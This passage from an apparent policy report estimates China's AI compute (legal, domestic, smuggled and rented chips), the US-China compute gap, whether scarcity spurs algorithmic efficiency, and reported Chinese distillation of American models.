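The fullest public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The figures in the table below are ChinaTalk's, except the one for diverted chips, which is a later estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). ChinaTalk's figure for diverted chips was 452,000.

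| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | about 3 million | |

The first row is the most reliable, because the sellers publish accounts and Nvidia made most of these models only for China. In the two years before the October 2022 rule, Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s, equivalent to 62,000 H100s. In the following year, they bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, together equivalent to 155,000 H100s. They therefore bought more than twice as much computing power in the first year of controls as in the previous two years. They then bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before the United States required a licence in April 2025,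 but by this measure those were equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. Chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD make up the rest.

Licensed sales have since added little to China's computing power. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated in November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025.

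Huawei made about three-quarters of the Chinese compute in the second row. Alibaba's chip division, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller companies made the rest. ChinaTalk took its chip counts largely from company reports, but it had to rely on advertised speeds, which outsiders have barely tested.

ChinaTalk's total for legal and Chinese-made chips, equivalent to just under 1.4 million H100s, falls between two Chinese official figures that offer a rough check. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits for the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that put the actual figure at 1,590 exaFLOP/s, or 1.6 million H100s if the speaker also meant 16 bits.

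In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated how many chips China's AI services and training runs would need, and also reached 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on an assumption that nobody has measured. ChinaTalk calculated a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 percent of the whole stock is in productive use at any time. At 40 percent, the answer would be 1.4 million.

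### Why a count of chips misleads

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about 14.3 million AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and China 4.6 million. That is a threefold gap. CSIS used data from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis and left out smuggled chips and foreign clouds. (One heading in the paper gives China 4.8 million, but the items under it add up to 4.6 million.)

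The projection for China was too high. It included 790,000 A800s and H800s, but ChinaTalk later counted 238,000. It also included 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.5 million, and 1.9 million Huawei chips, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.25 million.

Even if every projected chip had arrived, comparing chip counts would understate the gap, because 1.9 million H20s do only as much arithmetic as 284,000 H100s. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the 4.6 million chips would equal between 1.2 and 2.5 million H100s, depending on the mix of models. The five largest American cloud and internet companies owned the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. CSIS's threefold gap in chips is therefore more than fivefold in compute, and CSIS itself notes that the compute gap is larger.

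### What Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output range from about 1 to 4 percent of American output. In May 2026 Anthropic cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Feith (2026), of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, gave a lower estimate in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. In that estimate, Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American total of 6.89 million.

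The two estimates differ partly because Feith's compares Huawei with all American production. His numbers also come from a report that the Institute for Progress, another think tank, published in October 2025, when Huawei's prospects looked worse. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips and reported forecasts that output would fall in 2026 because of a lack of memory.

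Huawei's output rose instead. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have that of 23 million, so Huawei's share is just under 4 percent, and at most 6 percent. A B300 has about 3.5 times the total processing performance of an H100, so Huawei's output equals about 250,000 B300s, well above the top of Feith's range.

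Huawei managed this by getting around a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips connected to the processor by thousands of very fine wires. At the start of 2026, China's main producer, CXMT, was making too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of AI chips. So Huawei designed half of this year's chips, about 750,000, to use slower memory that CXMT could supply in volume. Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei had stockpiled from the South Korean company Samsung or that smugglers brought in during 2025. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

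A third of this year's production therefore depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile by the end of the year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as its domestic supply that year, it would reach only about 11 percent. Feith's figure looks too low for 2026 but may be a fair guide to later years.

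Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light, limits how good each chip can be. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, instead uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

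Repeated exposure also costs more and spoils more chips. Asia Society estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many usable chips. Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, a chip from 2022.

SMIC does not seem to be short of manufacturing capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and thought Huawei could make millions of processors a month with 20,000 wafers a month. But the extra processors are of little use without memory to go with them. Epoch AI expects that as China produces more high-bandwidth memory, the main limit will start shifting by 2028 from memory to the weaker performance of each chip.

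### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started from known cases, which court documents and journalists put at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, with a median assumption that a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles, which gave 700,000. A weighted combination of the two gave the 660,000 in the table.

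Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's plausible range is 10 to 80 percent. The total for known cases is also uncertain, because two cases account for nearly 90 percent of it. In the larger case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they state explicitly in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China.

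The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Grunewald recounts that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the two companies are right, the total from the known cases falls by about two-fifths.

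Earlier estimates are broadly compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, which shows how much these estimates depend on a few discoveries. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the total.

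The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They rely partly on private data but also cite public trade statistics. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are shipped. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia therefore appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

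Indirect trade is often legal, and the customs category includes ordinary servers too. Licensed H200s that pass through the United States would also widen the discrepancy. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. That is the cost of a server with eight advanced GPUs and far more than that of an ordinary one. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

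At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 220,000 GPUs. If all were B200s, they would have the computing power of 550,000 H100s, slightly more than the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. That is believable, but it accounts for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a smaller discrepancy for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

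It is also hard to tell how many chips 1.5 gigawatts represents. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted it to up to 1.5 million GPUs, at one kilowatt each. That is a quarter of the number of chips Nvidia will make this year, and if they were all B200s, they would equal 3.75 million H100s, more than the whole ledger. If 1.5 gigawatts is instead the power of data centres filled with H100s, including cooling and other equipment, it represents about 860,000 chips. The lower estimate is within Epoch AI's range and is much easier to believe.

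Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had opened the hearing by citing reports of both diversion and remote access (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

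Huang's testimony did not show how many chips were diverted. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that number the most important thing the hearings needed to establish, and says that Huang "could not, or would not" provide it.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk added up the data centres that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for unreported ones. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* also found no sign that cloud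 companies share such figures with the public or the US government.

Chinese developers can probably use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of delays in sending data over long distances. During training, the chips constantly exchange results with one another but rarely need to communicate with the engineers in China. Distance matters only if the developer splits one run among distant sites. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

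The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 H200s. A cluster like the one in Johor is far above that threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no estimate in its announcement of how much compute the rule would affect. At most, the rule could remove the whole entry, which is about a million H100-equivalents, or a third of what Chinese developers have.

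The immediate loss will probably be smaller, because the rule restricts new chips and does not switch off those already installed. A data-centre owner that fails to get a licence could keep its Chinese customers and give up further deliveries. Some owners seem to be giving up the Chinese customers instead. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, that banks have suspended loans for such projects, and that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

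The rule may deny Chinese developers more compute by preventing growth in what they rent abroad than by ending existing contracts. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If their rented compute had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from 1 million to about 3 million H100-equivalents in a year. Freezing it at 1 million would deny them about 2 million, twice what they could lose if every existing contract ended.

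### Chips that Beijing turns away

The Chinese government also reduces the supply. After Washington agreed in July 2025 to allow H20 sales again, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Feith told the Senate that China had received no H200s by April 2026 and that this might reflect "Chinese government resistance as much as U.S. discipline". He thought some officials wanted to make Chinese laboratories rely on Huawei, while others were perhaps holding out for Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips or already getting better chips by other routes.

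The controls could be keeping a large amount of computing power from Chinese developers. If Chinese companies had bought 500,000 H200s in 2026, they would have gained more computing power than from all their legal purchases of American chips up to the end of 2025. They received about 40,000. It is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to Beijing and how much to the strict conditions on the American licences. But the American controls are the reason there are no legal Blackwell sales.

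### How large the compute gap is

The earlier calculations of how far China would lag assumed an 11-fold compute gap, a figure from Anthropic's policy paper, which attributes it to "one study". The figure is a forecast that applies only if the United States tightens its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute. It does not describe the gap at the end of 2025.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at that time, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese developers could use 3 million of them, American companies had at most the other 17 million, and at least the 14 million that the five largest own. That is about five to six times as many as Chinese developers had. Using ChinaTalk's full range for China, the ratio could have been from three to ten times.

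The gap is much larger when measured by ownership instead of access. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled or rented chips. The five American companies owned about 14 times as much. A chip that Oracle rents to ByteDance counts as American by this measure, although a Chinese developer uses it.

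The gap is growing because Nvidia will make more compute in 2026 than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If China adds Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, 40,000 licensed H200s and 550,000 smuggled H100-equivalents this year, and its rented compute stays the same, it will have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The rest of the world will have nearly 40 million, about nine times as much. If the new rule also ended all foreign rentals, the gap would be about 12-fold. Anthropic's forecast is therefore reasonable for the near future if China loses remote access.

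The table applies the earlier formula for the lag, with effective compute growing 24-fold a year for both sides.

| Comparison | Compute gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS's projected chip count, end of 2025 | 3-fold | 4 months |
| Compute each side could use, end of 2025 | 5- to 6-fold | 6 to 7 months |
| Compute each side owned, end of 2025 | 14-fold | 10 months |
| Compute each side can use, end of 2026 | 9-fold | 8 months |
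| The same, without rented chips | 12-fold | 9 months |
| Anthropic's conditional forecast | 11-fold | 9 months |

The controls account for only part of each gap. If Chinese companies would have acquired a quarter of the world's AI compute without the controls, they would have had 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of 3 million, and the controls would account for a little over two months of the lag. On the same assumption, they would have had 11 million instead of 4.5 million at the end of 2026, and the controls would account for about four months. If their share without the controls would have been only 15 percent, the controls would have had almost no effect on how much compute they had by the end of 2025, though they still had to use weaker and more scattered chips.

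The fourth premise is therefore doubtful for the years up to 2025, when China made up much of the loss through smuggling and rented chips. It is more plausible from 2026 on, if the November rule holds and smuggling doesn't grow as fast as Nvidia's output.

### What one developer can gather

China's total computing power matters less than how much of it a single developer can bring together. CSIS argued that China could fall far behind overall and still match the largest American training runs by concentrating its chips. Those runs used about 100,000 GPUs at the time, and CSIS thought China could probably keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

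This is right for a single run. The 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP are only about 1 percent of the compute in the ledger. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate allows for a training cluster of 128,000 H100-equivalents, about four times as many. Larger clusters would be harder to build. A cluster equivalent to 300,000 H100s would take about 390,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025, which is 60 percent of all that ChinaTalk counted.

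It would be even harder for a Chinese developer to match all the computing power of a leading American company. Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than all Chinese developers combined can use. Anthropic had access to more than a million at the end of 2025. To give one laboratory as much as Anthropic had inside China, the government would have to take about half the chips in the country. Those chips are of many kinds. Nvidia and Huawei chips run different software, and smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support.

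China has begun to pool computing power in a national network, which CSIS compares to an electricity grid. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaFLOP/s, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s if measured at 16-bit precision. Such a network can send many separate jobs to idle chips, but it doesn't turn distant data centres into one cluster.

Huawei has made more progress within a single site. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its chips as one unit, while Nvidia's system connects 72 GPUs. The larger number of chips partly makes up for the weakness of each one.

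Concentration would also take chips from companies that are already short of them. Asia Society reports that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, capped daily new subscriptions to its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier number because demand had overwhelmed its servers.

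## Making up for missing chips with better algorithms and other firms' models

A developer that can't get more chips can try to make better use of the ones it has by looking for more efficient methods, reading about the methods other companies use, training on a stronger model's answers, or downloading a model that somebody else paid to train. All of these help a rival reach a capability that already exists. They do much less to help it take the lead, because the leader can use most of the same improvements and a rival can only copy what another developer has already built.

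### What the scarcity argument has to show

The claim that scarcity breeds efficiency became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap models unsettled American stock markets. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) states, "Scarcity fosters innovation." Engineers who can't buy more chips have to find more efficient methods, which a company with plenty of chips has little reason to look for. Brookings concluded that the controls might be speeding China up. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have the efficient methods as well.

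Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) made a milder version of the argument. It accepted that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but said their laboratories were "adapting around hardware constraints rather than being inhibited by them". It credited DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and synthetic data.

The argument has three parts: the controls caused the innovations, the innovations make up for the missing chips, and American companies can't simply adopt them too. If Chinese engineers would have found the same methods anyway, the controls still slow them down, because without the controls they would have had those methods and more chips. The controls also slow them down if the new methods are worth less than the missing chips. If American companies can copy the methods, Chinese models get better but the gap stays the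 same. A critic needs all three parts to show that the controls leave China's chances of being first unchanged, but can ignore what American companies do when arguing only that China will reach some fixed capability despite the controls.

Scarcity could cancel the effect of the controls if it pushed Chinese developers a few months ahead of where their methods would otherwise have been. On one assumption used earlier, they would have had 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 without the controls, instead of 3 million. Methods 1.7 times as efficient would make up the difference, a gain that takes less than four months if methods improve sixfold a year. For the end of 2026, the corresponding figures are 2.4 times and six months. These gains would not bring China level with the United States, because overcoming an 11-fold compute gap would require methods 16 months ahead of America's.

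Some evidence suggests that the controls changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, fine-tuning them cheaply and running them on small devices. They also counted "forks" on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are copies of a public project that developers make to work on it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. But ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rule and set off a rush into language models everywhere, so the timing doesn't prove that the controls caused these changes. In addition, most of the techniques that Chinese research shifted towards make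 models cheaper to adapt or run but do little for pretraining.

Export rules left DeepSeek with the H800's slow links, so its engineers worked around them, but this only recovered performance that the cut-down chip had lost. The mixture-of-experts design, which was more valuable, goes back to Google research from 2017. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 17 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of them. He thinks even this share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work.

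DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them within weeks. The claim that American companies can't do this is the weakest part of the scarcity argument.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) grants that scarcity forced DeepSeek to look for tricks, but points out that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90 percent of their chips. This is a good argument against the idea that scarcity is an advantage overall, but the tricks it prompts could still make up for part of the lost computing power.

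### Why a shared improvement leaves the gap in place

A developer whose methods are three times as efficient can do the same work with a third of the chips. Anthropic's policy paper is therefore not quite right to describe better algorithms as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". They are a substitute for chips when only one side has them. If both sides do, they multiply both sides' compute and the ratio between the two doesn't change.

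Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what follows from this. In their model, a developer's money buys a certain amount of compute, and the compute produces a certain level of performance:

**performance = a(h(investment))**

Here *h* turns dollars into FLOP and improves as chips get cheaper, while *a* turns FLOP into performance and improves as algorithms get better. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvement lets every developer get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect, so the leader has something better by the time a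 smaller developer can afford what the leader had last year.

The follower catches up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer brings any useful improvement. Some military uses of AI, such as recognising a tank in a photograph, may have a similar ceiling. Other uses, such as trading or litigation, are direct contests, where the side with even a slightly better model can win most of the time.

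The Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar argument by comparing AI to cars. If Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, it argues, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. Likewise, more efficient algorithms would make computing power more valuable, but only while there are further gains in capability worth having. For AGI, there probably are, since few if any people think today's models are close to a ceiling in research or cyberattack.

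### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

A shared improvement can even widen the gap if it works better for whoever has more compute. Researchers therefore distinguish scale-independent improvements, which save the same proportion of compute in training runs of any size, from scale-dependent improvements, which save a larger proportion in larger runs.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested the distinction with two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. The researchers first trained a plain version of each for 50,000 steps and recorded its loss. They then changed one method at a time and counted how many steps the altered model took to reach the same loss. A gain of 2 means the altered model needed half as many steps.

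| Method | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding (tells the network how far apart tokens are) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

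FlashAttention reorganises the arithmetic so that the chip moves less data. By itself, it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 but barely changed the number of steps.

The researchers had classed the methods in the first three rows as scale-independent and the last two as scale-dependent. The results only partly support this. The last two methods improved with size, from harmful to roughly neutral, but the gain from the first three together fell by almost half. The figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both multi-query and sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the plain version, so by the researchers' definition their gains should be at least 1. Both models were also tiny and got less than a tenth of the training that the full-size version normally gets.

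The paper's survey of earlier work is more informative. It puts the gain from the transformer at 20- to 50-fold and from mixture-of-experts at 7- to 11-fold, and says both depend on scale. Layer normalisation and rotary embedding, which work at any scale, gave about 1.7-fold each. The researchers conclude that restricting hardware may slow progress but can't stop it. Because the largest gains depend on scale, any slowdown would probably affect the most valuable advances.

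Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a similar result with more careful experiments. They removed recent improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the scale-independent improvements cut the compute needed by less than tenfold. Combining several improvements, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains.

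Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Two changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold gain came when developers found that they had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. In a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress of those years might give just a 20-fold gain. They conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones, and that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably.

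For Chinese developers, though, the handicap is moderate. By the same extrapolation, the transformer's advantage grows by about 63 percent each time compute grows fourfold. A rival with an eleventh of the leader's compute would then gain a bit less than half as much from such a change, or about 150-fold if the leader gains 352-fold. Chinese developers can also easily train at the scale that matters in these studies. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek used about 250 times that for V3.

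All of this relies on extrapolating from models with fewer than 30 million weights. The experiments also leave out better training data and reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the recent progress.

### Whether finding improvements takes chips

An improvement that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and calculated from the original papers how much compute each had taken. Limiting every researcher to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. Google's researchers developed the transformer on one machine with eight P100 GPUs, which date from 2016. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow a rival's algorithmic progress.

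His figures leave out a lot of compute. They cover only successful, published experiments, and mostly those in the paper that introduced an idea, not the later tests that showed it worked in large models. They also exclude the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The compute behind each innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That would be out of reach for most universities, but a Chinese company with 50,000 such chips could still work on 50 such projects at once.

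*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from AI companies to estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between research effort and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A value well above 1 means that more research effort can largely make up for less compute, and a value of 0 means that it can't at all. The estimate was 2.58 assuming that research depends on total compute. Assuming that it depends on the number of experiments close to frontier size, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough.

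The history of the transformer suggests that small experiments are enough to come up with an idea for a better algorithm but not to find out how useful it is. This limitation is less of a problem for a follower, which can leave the large tests to the leader, than for a developer trying to be first.

### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is the most direct way to benefit from another company's chips. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), discards the bad answers, and trains its own model (the student) to predict the good ones token by token. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

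How much a model learns from another model's outputs depends on what those outputs reveal. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of three American models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the small model initially scored 0.8 percent. Training on only questions and final answers raised its score to 3.4 percent, while training on written reasoning raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. On the much harder MATH test, final answers raised its score from 1 to 11 percent, and written reasoning raised it to only 12 to 16 percent. The small model evidently learned to work through problems in steps, but this helped much less when the steps were difficult.

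Companies can therefore partly protect their models by hiding the reasoning or showing only a summary, although students still learned something from summaries. A better teacher doesn't always help the student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that distillation improved the student in most cases but did little for three logic tasks. Replacing a 14-billion-weight teacher with a 72-billion-weight one brought no consistent benefit on those tasks.

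The teacher's answers don't include its weights, its training recipe or the software the leader uses to keep a huge cluster running. They give the follower examples of what a good model does, which are useful for catching up with that model but of little use for building the next one.

The distillation step takes very little compute. Suppose a developer collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens, and trains a model like DeepSeek-V3 on them once. This takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula (6 × weights used per token × tokens), which is 0.2 percent of V3's pretraining, or about 5,000 H100-hours. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $480,000. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories still need some minimum of compute to distil effectively. If so, they need most of that compute to pretrain a student good enough to learn from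 a strong teacher, and for any reinforcement learning afterwards.

Distillation usually leaves the follower behind because it can't begin until the follower has access to the teacher model, and by then the leader is already working on the next one. Followers can react quickly. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank on technology and security. But the follower still has to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. A student can overtake its teacher if the developer combines several teachers or adds enough reinforcement learning of its own, though reinforcement learning requires chips, which the follower is short of. And if the leader keeps its first AGI inside the company, outsiders won't be able to distil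 it.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month OpenAI wrote to a House committee about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", Defense One (2026) reported. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He named no companies and announced no penalties. He conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

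Anthropic later attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. In September it attributed 151 million queries to Alibaba itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

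In the strongest official claim, a joint security advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and published no estimate of how much any model had gained. Some of the details can't be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September.

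China's Commerce Ministry said that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). Beijing also threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). In the state-run *Global Times*, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). He is right that the whole industry uses it, but that doesn't address the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to distil models they had no permission to use.

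Experiments have shown that distillation works. Chinese companies probably distil American models on a large scale, since several American companies and agencies report it. But those companies and agencies have published little of the underlying evidence, so outsiders can't check who ran the accounts or how many exchanges there were. It is also unknown how much Chinese models have gained. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions but concedes that the public record "does not yet show how central" distillation is to any particular laboratory.

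The published counts suggest that distillation matters much more to some firms than to others. SCSP lists 13 million exchanges with Claude for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and only 150,000 for DeepSeek. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's would total 300 million tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion it used to pretrain V3. The Claude figure gives little reason to think that DeepSeek's models depend on distillation, although a small set of good examples can teach a useful skill and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI.

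Supporters of the controls have a reason to emphasise distillation, because it explains how Chinese models stay close to the frontier without implying that the controls have failed. Critics would rather credit Chinese engineering. The two explanations also lead to different policies, because if distillation keeps Chinese models close, American companies could widen the gap by guarding their models better, without any change in the chip rules. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. It is harder to stop Chinese developers from buying records of other people's conversations with American models, which Martindale describes as another route.

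### Published methods and downloadable models

Chip controls don't restrict access to published research. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains to two changes that Google researchers published in 2017 and 2022. Developers everywhere could use both immediately.

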